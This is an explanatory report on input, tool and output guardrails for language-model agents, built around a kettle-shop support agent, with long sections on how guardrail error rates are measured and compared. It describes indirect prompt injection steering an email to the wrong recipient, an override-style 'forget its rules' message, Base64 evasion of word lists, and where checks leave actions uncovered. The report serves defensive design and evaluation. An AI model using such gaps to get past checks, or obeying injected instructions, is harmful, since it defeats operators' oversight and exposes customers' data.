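# Input and output guardrails for deployed language-model agents: how they work, what is documented and what is missing

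## Where guardrails sit in an agent's work

A guardrail is an automatic check that runs outside a large language model while the software using the model is running. It can block, alter or flag content or an action, but it does not change the model itself. The check may be a simple pattern match for card numbers, a small classifier, or a second language model instructed to answer one question about what the first one received or wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) document such checks as ordinary product features.

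Guardrails matter more when a model can act as well as produce text, because it may have already emailed a mistake to somebody by the time anyone notices. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search, a database or an email service until it has finished a task. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots as agents, because in a chatbot the model does not control the course of the work.

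*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the common terminology for monitoring as nascent, and guardrail vendors use "input" and "output" in conflicting ways. It helps to tie each word to a specific point in an agent's work.

### The loop, one crossing at a time

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent with tools to search the web, look up customer records, and send email. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 leaks, asks whether the maker has recalled it, and requests return instructions by email.

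Developers often call the program around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the support agent's loop has the same structure. The harness puts the user's message into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then either gives a final reply, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

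To use one of the shop's tools, the model writes out the tool's name and arguments in a structured format. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, the developer's application must then execute the call and return the result. A check on actions can run after the model requests the call and before the application executes it.

For the leaking kettle, content crosses a boundary eight times:

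1. User to model: the customer's message enters the prompt.
2. Model to tool: the model requests a web search for a recall of that kettle.
3. Tool to model: the search results, which strangers wrote, join the prompt.
4. Model to tool: the model requests the customer record for order 4417.
5. Tool to model: the customer's name, home address, email address and purchases join the prompt.
6. Model to tool: the model requests an email and supplies the recipient, the subject and the body.
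7. Tool to model: the email service returns a confirmation.
8. Model to user: a reply in the chat window tells the customer that instructions are on the way.

Eight is a small number. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

The prompt also accumulates text as the agent works. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, the context (all the text available to the model) does not reset between passes through the loop. When the model writes the email at crossing 6, its prompt therefore contains both the strangers' web text and the customer's home address. An instruction hidden in a web page can enter at crossing 3 and cause the model to send the email to the wrong recipient at crossing 6. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes this as indirect prompt injection,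 in which the attacker plants text where the agent will retrieve it and never talks to the agent directly.

OpenAI's practical guide distinguishes data tools, such as web search and record lookup, which fetch information, from action tools, such as email, which change something in the world. The distinction helps rank risks, but data tools can also cause harm. For example, if the model ran a second search after crossing 5 and put the customer's address in the query, the search would send personal data outside the shop.

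### Whose input, whose output

The search results at crossing 3 are both the search tool's output and the model's next input. Vendors' names for tool results reflect both roles. In OpenAI's function-calling interface, a tool's result has the type "function_call_output", and the developer appends it to a list that the sample code calls the input. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models* describes the same message as "a special kind of input". Anthropic's toolkit emits each tool result as a "UserMessage", the type it also uses for messages a user sends mid-run, although no user wrote the result.

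The email at crossing 6 is the model's output and the email tool's input. The customer who opens it will also regard it as the agent's output, but most product documentation uses "output" only for the final reply.

A code sample from AWS shows how the labels can mislead a developer. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* builds checks around a web-search tool and a customer-record tool. Its checking function takes a label, INPUT or OUTPUT, that selects which set of policies to apply. The function checks the user's message as INPUT. It also checks the arguments the model writes for a tool as INPUT, and the results the model is about to read as OUTPUT. At the tool boundary, the labels therefore describe what enters and leaves the tool, not the model. The code is consistent, but a developer who set up a rule for input only, expecting it to screen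 everything the model reads, would leave the web results outside that rule.

Microsoft largely avoids the trouble in Foundry, its platform for building agents, by naming four "intervention points" where a guardrail can act: user input, tool call, tool response, and output, which Microsoft defines as the final completion returned to the user. In the kettle run, user input is crossing 1, the tool calls are crossings 2, 4 and 6, the tool responses are crossings 3, 5 and 7, and output is crossing 8. Microsoft still marks the two tool points as preview features, and they apply only to agents.

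The Agent Control Specification, an open specification from Microsoft, uses a finer division of eight points, adding checks before and after each model call and at the agent's startup and shutdown. Its "input" point covers the user's message, while "pre_model_call" covers the full context sent to the model. On the first call, the two contain much the same material. By the third of the four model calls in the kettle run, however, the context also contains a web page and a customer record, which a check on the user's message alone would not read.

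### Guardrails and monitoring

Three questions tell the kinds of check apart: what content reaches the check, when the check runs, and whether it can stop the action.

An input guardrail checks content, usually the user's message, before the model acts on it. In the kettle run it works at crossing 1, where it can end the whole run. In Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, a failed input check returns a preset message and the service discards the model's work, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, according to its *Guardrails* documentation, input guardrails run on the initial user input, and only for the first agent in a workflow, so they would not check the web page at crossing 3. Whether an input guardrail stops a run in time also depends on whether the model waits for the check to finish (blocking execution) or runs alongside it (parallel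 execution).

An output guardrail runs at crossing 8, before the agent's answer reaches a user or another system, and can withhold the reply or mask part of it. It cannot block or mask the email, which left at crossing 6, even if the email and the chat reply contain the same words. Assuming that an output guardrail covers everything an agent sends is probably the easiest mistake to make about agents, because in a plain chatbot the reply is the only thing that leaves. Bolin makes the related point that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while the closing message only signals that the work is over. Checking the model at every call does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bedrock's guardrails validate the prompt and the response each time the application invokes the model, but AWS lists tool parameters among the things they leave unchecked.

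A tool guardrail receives the arguments of a tool call before the tool runs, or the result afterwards. Only a check before the call can stop the action. According to the documentation of Strands Agents, the toolkit that AWS's sample uses, a check before a tool call may deny the call, ask for confirmation or change the arguments, among other options. A check after the call may only let the result pass or transform it. Checking the result of the web search is still useful, since much of the danger lies in the model reading the text, but a check after the email has been sent is too late. Microsoft's worked example for the Agent Control Specification applies its rule before the call and denies any proposed email to an external address. A support agent's customers are all external, so it needs a different rule, such as one that compares the recipient with the address in the customer record.

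Even tool guardrails may not cover every tool. In OpenAI's toolkit, they run on every call to a function tool that the developer has defined, but not on calls to tools that OpenAI hosts. If the shop used a hosted web search instead of its own search function, the toolkit's tool guardrails would not run at crossings 2 and 3.

Monitoring means recording and reviewing what an agent does in order to detect problems, without necessarily stopping anything. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any measurement of a system in operation, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. A monitor can cover all eight crossings together, which is its advantage over a check at a single point. Kim and colleagues argue that this wider view helps reveal threats in which no single input or action looks malicious. A recall search, a record lookup and an email are each routine for the shop, and a reviewer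 might notice a problem only after seeing that the agent has sent forty customers' records to the same address.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, uses "runtime guardrails" more broadly, for checks before, during and after execution, including audits of recorded runs. This report uses "guardrail" only for checks that act while the agent runs, because operators care most about whether an action such as sending an email was stopped, and a later review can't stop it.

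Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control evaluates only the actions that cross its position, and that a "checked" action has not necessarily been judged correctly. A guardrail's placement therefore determines only which actions it can check, and its error rate has to be measured separately.

### Refusals, permissions, sandboxes and human approval

Four other controls often appear beside guardrails, and product pages sometimes run them together.

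A trained refusal happens inside the model, which declines a request because its developer trained it to. Anthropic's toolkit marks these refusals with the stop reason "refusal", so an application can tell them from a normal ending. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting agents' tool calls, contrasts training safety into a model with using an external verifier, which needs no retraining and can catch mistakes the trained model still makes. Like trained refusals, written instructions in the prompt are not guardrails. Microsoft calls them useful but unenforceable, because they are in the same stream of text as user messages, retrieved pages and possibly an attacker's words.

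A permission is a rule, fixed in advance, about which tools, data or accounts an agent may use. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can list disallowed tools, and the harness blocks them regardless of other settings. Such a rule would prevent the support agent from using email, whatever the message contained. Microsoft illustrates the limit of this approach with an access token for the chat service Slack. Using the token to post a meeting summary is fine, but the same token becomes dangerous after the agent has read a confidential document, and conventional access control does not track what the agent has read. In practice, permissions overlap with tool guardrails, because Anthropic's permission rules can also approve particular commands, which requires checking their arguments.

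A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network connections a running program can reach. It does not judge whether an action within those limits is a good idea. It may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from external servers must enforce their own guardrails. The sandbox would therefore not restrict an email tool connected through an external server.

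Human approval pauses the run before a sensitive action until someone decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a state that the application can store. Once the application approves or rejects the pending call, the same run resumes from that state. The page allows "a person or policy" to make the decision, so the pause does not guarantee that a human reviewed the call. Kim and colleagues write that frequent prompts tire people, and that users without security training may approve risky actions blindly.

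Existing agents differ in which of these controls they use. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, all of which had some monitoring. The three coding agents all asked for human approval but had no input guardrails. Two of the three web-browsing agents had input guardrails, and none of the three asked for approval.

For the kettle run, the controls line up as follows.

| Control | Where it acts in the example | Can it stop the email? |
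|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | Customer's message (crossing 1) | Only by ending the run before the email step |
| Tool guardrail on arguments | Search query, record request, email (2, 4, 6) | Yes, at crossing 6 |
| Tool guardrail on results | Web text, customer record, confirmation (3, 5, 7) | Only indirectly, by keeping bad content out of the prompt |
| Output guardrail | Reply in the chat window (8) | No |
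| Monitoring | Record of all eight crossings | Not by itself |
| Trained refusal | Inside the model, at any of its four calls | Yes, if the model declines to request it |
| Permission | Before any tool runs (2, 4, 6) | Yes, by barring the email tool |
| Sandbox | Around a tool while it runs | Only if the email tool runs inside it and the sandbox blocks its connection |
| Human approval | Pause before the email tool runs (6) | Yes |

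## How guardrail performance is measured and how far to trust a figure

A guardrail in the right place can still let a violation through or stop something harmless. Most published scores summarise these two errors. The scores are easy to misread, mainly because the most quoted ones don't account for how rare violations are.

### Why a good check can produce mostly false alarms

Recall is the share of real violations that a check flags. If the kettle shop's agent receives 100 harmful requests and the input guardrail flags 90 of them, its recall is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check flags. Some sources instead report 100% minus one of these rates. Specificity, for example, is the share of harmless cases that a check lets through.

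Neither rate means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a recall of 100%. But evaluations often overlook false positives and how much computation a guardrail needs, according to *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and it is what a person working through the alerts will notice. It depends on the two rates above and on prevalence, the share of all cases that are real violations:

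precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The top of the fraction is the true alerts and the bottom is all alerts. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and its guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The guardrail flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 198. Only 90 of the 288 alerts are real, so precision is 31%. The same guardrail looks very different at other prevalences:

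| Harmful share of 10,000 requests | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Test sets often contain about as many violations as harmless cases, so vendors tend to report precision from the top row. Violations are rarer in their customers' traffic, so the precision customers get is closer to the lower figures near the bottom.

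Mintlify-hosted documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, shows the effect on real data. One input check, in which a language model judges the user's message, had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.47 on a dataset where 31.1% of the samples were harmful. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which 7.2% were harmful, recall was similar at 0.85, but precision fell to 0.16.

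Accuracy, the share of all cases a check gets right, is a poor guide when violations are rare. In the same figures, LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta, scored 94.4% accuracy on ToxicChat but caught only 44% of the harmful prompts. A check that never flagged anything would have scored 92.8%.

In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0% if 2% of citations are false, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are fine. However, the benchmark's ranking of the tools does not depend on how common false citations are. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between tools even if it doesn't show how many of their alerts will be worth reading.

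That number requires an estimate of prevalence, which is often the least reliable input. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that look for agents going beyond their instructions. Its best monitor had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of 60% at the test set's prevalence of 8.1%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same monitor's precision would be 15%. *StepShield* calls its base rate realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also assumes that 8% of cases are malicious, but it takes that figure from studies of chatbot queries published in 2023 and 2024, and acknowledges that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The rate might be far lower for a shop whose customers mostly ask about products.

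### Thresholds and ROC AUC

Many checks produce a score and raise a flag when it reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless cases. NeuralTrust, which sells guardrail models, reports results for its toxic-text detector at three thresholds. At 0.95, the detector has a recall of 88.6% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. These rates rise to 92.1% and 2.4% at 0.85, and to 94.5% and 3.4% at 0.65. A recall and a false positive rate describe the detector's actual performance only if both come from the same threshold.

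A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), citing work from 2015, notes that prevalence affects summaries based on precision but not those based on the ROC curve.

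ROC AUC is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't help predict what share of alerts will be correct. NeuralTrust's toxicity detector has a ROC AUC of 0.992 out of a possible 1, but if 1% of texts were toxic, its precision at the middle threshold would be about 28%. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* reports ROC AUC and precision at set levels of recall, and the latter is closer to what an operator has to decide.

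### How errors add up over a run

The figures so far are for one check on one piece of content. An agent's run may pass through dozens of checks, and a false alarm at any of them can interrupt it. If each check has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, about 33% of harmless runs with 40 checks are interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99^40). The share is about 8% with one check at each of the kettle run's eight crossings, and 87% with 200 checks. To keep interruptions to 5% of harmless 40-check runs, a developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.13% per check.

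Independence is a strong assumption here. If an odd product name triggers the check every time it appears, the false alarms cluster in a few runs. At a 1% rate per check, the share of interrupted runs could be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs set off every check, to 40%, if no run sets off two. Measuring false alarms over whole runs is therefore more reliable than multiplying per-check rates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites one such measurement, in which a set of general monitoring rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs and 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents.

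Interruptions also leave safe tasks unfinished. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that act in a physical setting and found that the share of safe tasks completed was closely tied to the false positive rate. One agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks with no guardrail. It completed 45.15% with a guardrail that wrongly flagged 26.76% of safe cases. When the guardrail also received the agent's camera image, the false positive rate fell to 18.12% and completion rose to 50.67%.

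Most guardrail scores still come from single prompts. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored only prompts in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026), and said future benchmarks need tests across several turns and tool calls.

### What a second layer adds

Developers often put two checks in sequence, hoping that the second will catch what the first misses. Suppose each has a recall of 90%. Out of 1,000 violations, the first check misses 100, and if the second catches 90% of those, only 10 get through. But the second check's 90% was measured on all kinds of violations, and the 100 that the first check missed are probably harder to catch than average. If the second check catches half of them, 50 get through. The combined miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate *on the violations the first one missed*,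 and only a test on those violations can measure the second rate.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two language models as judges on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Each missed 10.5% of them, or about 59 actions. If their errors had been independent, the two would have had about 6 misses in common. They had 29, so the second judge caught only about half of what the first let through, even though it caught almost 90% of the full set.

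Pairing a judge with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, about 75, and the judge caught all but 7 of those. That is a recall of about 91%, close to its overall recall.

Rules and language models seem to fail on different actions, while two language models seem to fail on the same ones. Yang cautions that some actions may simply be hard for any judge, and the data cannot separate that from a weakness the language models share. The rules also had some advantage because their developers had tuned them on part of the test data. On a separate set of 87 actions that should be blocked, in areas the rules did not target, the rules missed 52.9%. None of the tests included an attacker who adapts to the checks.

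For a buyer, the most useful result may be that improving one check's score can leave the whole stack's miss rate unchanged. Adding a pack of cloud-computing rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses. But when the rule layer was combined with three judges, the pack caught nothing that the existing rules and judges had missed.

False alarms increase as layers are added, since any layer can stop a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, estimated from separate tests of seven layers that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts. When they tested the full stack, it refused 83%. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* describes tools that test each type of check individually, so teams that use them still have to test the checks together.

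### Small tests and familiar test data

A guardrail's score on a test sample is an estimate with a margin of error, even when the vendor reports a single number. If a guardrail catches 120 of 150 violations, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 86%. Another guardrail that scored 84% on the same number of cases might be no better. A sample of 150 violations is realistic, since OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a test set with 150 violating and 150 acceptable statements.

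Small samples are an even bigger problem for estimates of the false positive rate. A check that raises no false alarms on 150 harmless cases could still have a true rate of about 2%. If violations make up 1% of traffic, a guardrail with 80% recall has a precision of 100% when its false positive rate is zero, but only 29% when the rate is 2%. A useful estimate of a rate that must stay below one in a thousand requires thousands of harmless cases.

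A larger sample does not make a score reliable if the guardrail has already been exposed to the test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) discloses that its guard model had been exposed to part of a Russian test set, and warns that the model's recall of 0.999 there is not an independent estimate of how well it generalises. On another test, removing a contaminated category on which the model scored 0.996 lowered its recall from 0.806 to 0.784. The drop is modest, though the removal also changed the mix of attacks.

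A test can overstate a guardrail's performance even if it contains none of the guardrail's training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. The usual method tests them on other prompts from the same datasets, and a stricter one tests them on a dataset left out of training entirely. The usual method gave a ROC AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. Fomin, who works at the agent-security company Zenity, found that such detectors partly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from.

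NeuralTrust's 99.8% recall for malicious instructions hidden in retrieved content comes from the easier kind of test. The company states that it tested the model on a held-out part of the model's own training corpus. The link between training and test data can also be less obvious. The safety classifier WildGuard was trained on the dataset WildGuardMix, according to Mozilla's *WildGuard* page, and Artificial Analysis tested it partly on WildGuardTest, a dataset from the same institute.

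### Published prompts against new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

The headline gap needs careful interpretation because it compares accuracy on two sets with different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that lets almost everything through will score well on the harmless prompts and so look much better on the public set. The paper's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of *harmful* prompts each model caught. The ranges in the last two columns reflect uncertainty about how each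 model handled the ten harmless new prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

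The drop is real and very large for the three strongest models. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the mixture of prompts.

It is less clear why the strong models' scores fell. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, but says that this cannot be proven and that the new prompts might be different in kind. The second explanation has some merit, because some of the new prompts that count as violations ask a shop to bend its returns policy, and a general safety model has little reason to flag those. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points, and Young wrote the prompts expecting them to be difficult. The study supports a warning against reading public benchmark scores as forecasts, but it does not reliably estimate how much any one model would miss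 in a particular product.

### Scores that cannot be compared

Two scores can differ because the guardrails differ or because the tests do. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a software library that covers many guardrails, deals with this by rule. According to its page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if five things match:

- the revision of the dataset
- the label mapping, meaning which of the dataset's labels count as violations
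- the metric
- the threshold policy
- the harness, here meaning the software that ran the test

The software groups scores by these five properties and never ranks them across groups. It therefore separates scores from two versions of ToxicChat, even though a sales table would give both the same name. It also separates F1 at a fixed threshold from F1 at the best threshold for the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and choosing the threshold after seeing the answers can raise it but never lower it. Because F1 includes precision, it also changes with the share of harmful samples in the dataset. The language-model input check from the NeMo documentation scored 0.62 on the dataset with more harmful samples and 0.27 on ToxicChat.

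The registry also records whether a score came from a publication or from Mozilla's own run, and it flags scores where the guardrail was trained on the test dataset. It shows a missing score as a dash rather than a zero, so that an untested guardrail doesn't appear to have failed.

Label mapping, the choice of which answers count as catches and which as misses, deserves more attention than it usually gets. In Yang's tests, a judge could answer "review", which passes the action to a human, and one judge did so on 47 of the 560 actions. Changing whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred more often. For the shop, how to count "review" depends on whether anybody is on duty to check the email before it is sent.

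Artificial Analysis made its results easier to compare by giving every model the same 7,232 prompts and publishing the instructions it used. Its headline score is the average of F1 across three datasets, weighted equally. About 7% of the prompts in one dataset are toxic and 44% in another are unsafe, so the average doesn't measure performance on any particular mix of traffic. The firm also reports recall and specificity separately, and these are the right inputs to the precision formula.

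### Five grades of evidence

The conclusions a reader can draw from a claim depend on who made it and how much they disclosed. Most of the available evidence on guardrails falls into one of five grades.

| Grade | What it consists of | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Documented behaviour | The vendor specifies what the product does, and a user can check by running it | What a check reads and what happens when it fires, but no error rate |
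| Bare figure | The vendor gives a number without the data or method behind it | That the vendor makes the claim |
| Developer measurement | The vendor gives a number and describes its dataset and method | Performance on that dataset, which others can examine and perhaps repeat |
| Outside measurement | People with no stake in the product measured it | A fairer comparison, still limited to the test data |
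| Field evidence | Results from real use, such as production error rates or incident reports | How the guardrail behaved in that deployment |

Documented behaviour is often the most dependable grade of evidence, because a developer can check it directly, for example by confirming in an afternoon that a check skips tool results. A bare figure, such as the 99% that AWS advertises for its checks based on formal logic, provides none of the inputs needed to calculate precision.

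It is not always clear how independent an outside test is. Artificial Analysis carried out its test "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose models were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces many requests for human approval with automatic checks. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that, even on Anthropic's favourable figures, auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. Paying for a test does not make the result wrong, but a sponsor can influence what gets tested and whether the results are published. A milder problem is that companies can choose which outside results to publicise. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a third-party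 leaderboard, but a company has less reason to write about a leaderboard on which it ranked lower.

Field evidence is also incomplete, because nobody sees most of the violations that a guardrail misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026, in which a model graded how harmful the actions were. The sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. It can show what kinds of harm occur in real work, but it can't be used to measure auto mode's recall because it excludes harmful sessions that the pipeline missed.

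### When the vendor runs the contest

Vendor-run comparisons are developer measurements with an added conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses the data, the settings and the competing products. In each example below, the vendor's own product ranked first.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* scores the company's jailbreak detector at 0.8118 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, an old general-purpose model, at 0.8101. The accompanying text calls Guardrails AI the top performer, but with about 2,950 samples in the listed dataset, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.0017. The index also lists response times of under two milliseconds for Claude 3 Haiku, though the unit is presumably seconds. Guardrails AI also comes first in the hallucination category, scoring 0.7662 against the runner-up's 0.7516 on 693 samples.

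NeuralTrust's comparison discloses more, enough for a reader to check its main claim. The company says that its jailbreak detector leads AWS's Bedrock Guardrails by 18 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates". Its table gives a recall of 92.0% and a false positive rate of 2.3% for NeuralTrust, against 74.1% and 0.0% for Bedrock. The false positive rates differ, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are jailbreaks, NeuralTrust's detector would catch 92 and raise about 228 false alarms. Bedrock's would catch 74 and raise at most about 5, allowing for rounding. Many operators would prefer Bedrock's result, though some would prefer NeuralTrust's. NeuralTrust reports a precision of 97.6% because half of its test prompts were attacks; at 1% prevalence, precision would be 29%. The company acknowledges a "home-field advantage", since it built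 the test around its own categories, and calls the rivals' results indicative.

Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports the widest margin, with 94.4% accuracy for the company's own tool and between 53.6% and 62.3% for six others. The test used the company's own benchmark, PlaceboBench, in which seven models answered 69 questions about medicines. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the sample is effectively smaller than the total of 483 answers. Microsoft's tool could not process the longer documents and ran on only 294 answers.

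Blue Guardrails says that flagging every answer would score about 45%, so flagging none would score about 55%, slightly more than the weakest tool. The company searched for the best threshold for the tools that return a score, which favoured its rivals. The result may fairly reflect how these tools perform on long regulatory documents, but someone else needs to repeat the test because Blue Guardrails designed it and won by 30 points.

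The contests also give conflicting results for products that appear in more than one. MiniCheck, a tool from Bespoke Labs, came a close second of five in Guardrails AI's hallucination ranking, but it was one of the six tools that Blue Guardrails judged only marginally better than guessing.

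## Input guardrails: how incoming requests are screened

Suppose three more messages reach the kettle shop's support agent. One customer asks how to kill the limescale in a kettle. Another tells the agent to forget its rules and refund every order from this year. A third wants the home address on order 4418, which belongs to a neighbour. An input guardrail should let the limescale question through and stop the other two before the agent starts work. Screening methods range from a plain text search to a reasoning model that can take seconds per message, and they fail on different messages.

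### Word lists and patterns

The simplest check searches a message for listed words, or for patterns such as the digits of a payment card. It needs no model, so it takes little compute, and a developer can see exactly which entry caused a match. But it is too crude for most harmful requests. A list that includes "kill" would wrongly block the limescale question and miss the request for the neighbour's address, which contains no alarming word.

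XSTest, a hand-written test set that Artificial Analysis used in its benchmark, tests for false alarms of this sort. It has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. Trained models also raise these false alarms. Mozilla's documentation page *Qwen3 Guard* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts (12.8%).

Word lists also miss encoded text. Base64, for example, rewrites text as a string of letters and digits in which the listed words no longer appear. A pattern can detect a long encoded string but can't decode it.

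A more flexible check stores whole prompts from known attacks and measures how closely a new message resembles them. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,400 stored prompts this way as the first stage of a larger system. In one test, the system matched a harmless request for a debugging exercise for interns to a "Coding Mentor" role-play prompt, which came from a public collection of jailbreaks but looks innocent itself. A larger library would cover more attacks, but it could also include more innocent-looking prompts.

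### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to distinguish safe from unsafe messages using labelled examples. Most current classifiers follow the pattern set by Meta's Llama Guard (2023), a language model fine-tuned to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe against a fixed list of risk categories.

The categories a classifier screens for matter as much as the model itself. Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. One of NVIDIA's classifiers covers 23, including privacy and fraud. The request for the neighbour's address fits NVIDIA's privacy category but none of ShieldGemma's four. The refund message fits either list only loosely, because the customer wants the agent to break the shop's rules rather than provide dangerous information.

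The smallest classifiers tend to specialize in a few kinds of unsafe content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models on 79,331 text samples. EthicalEye, with 270 million parameters, caught 92% of the profanity and 90% of the harassment, more than any other model, but only 19% of the violent content. MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech detector with 110 million parameters, caught 16% of the unsafe samples overall.

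Harsh and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and recall across 14 models, and conclude that larger models are not safer. But the models came from different companies and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more informative comparison, between two sizes of the same model family, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard. On prompts, the version with 0.6 billion parameters had an F1 of 88.2%, and the version with 8 billion had 88.3%. The larger version did better on the working text that reasoning models write before they answer, with an F1 of 84.3% against 76.6% for the smaller one. A developer who only needs to screen incoming requests may therefore gain little from the larger model.

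A team with enough labelled examples can train a classifier for one narrow rule. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes a model at Airbnb with 2 billion effective parameters that screens content for violations of the company's pricing and payment policy. On 10,000 held-out examples, it matched the quality of frontier models in under 100 milliseconds, at about 1% of the cost. Airbnb needs a score within 200 milliseconds to decide whether to publish the content. The classifier screens content that users publish rather than requests to an agent, but a shop that wanted to detect refund abuse would face a similar problem. It would also need a large set of labelled refund requests, which a new shop doesn't have.

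### Models that read a written policy

In the method that takes the most computation, a model reads a written policy along with the message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which anyone can download and run. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about which content breaks a policy.

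The developer supplies the policy as the model's standing instructions and the customer's message as the text to judge. The model returns a label and the reasoning behind it. The developer can also choose a low, medium or high level of reasoning effort.

For example, the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its own tests defines a "request" for harmful help and distinguishes it from a "benign mention", such as a question about the history of terrorism. It also lists the violations, gives six worked examples, specifies the output format, and forbids the model from following instructions inside the message it is judging. The kettle shop could add rules that prohibit requests for other people's details or for refunds outside the returns policy, and that allow questions about cleaning. If the returns policy changed, the shop could update the guardrail by editing a sentence, whereas a trained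 classifier would probably need new examples and retraining.

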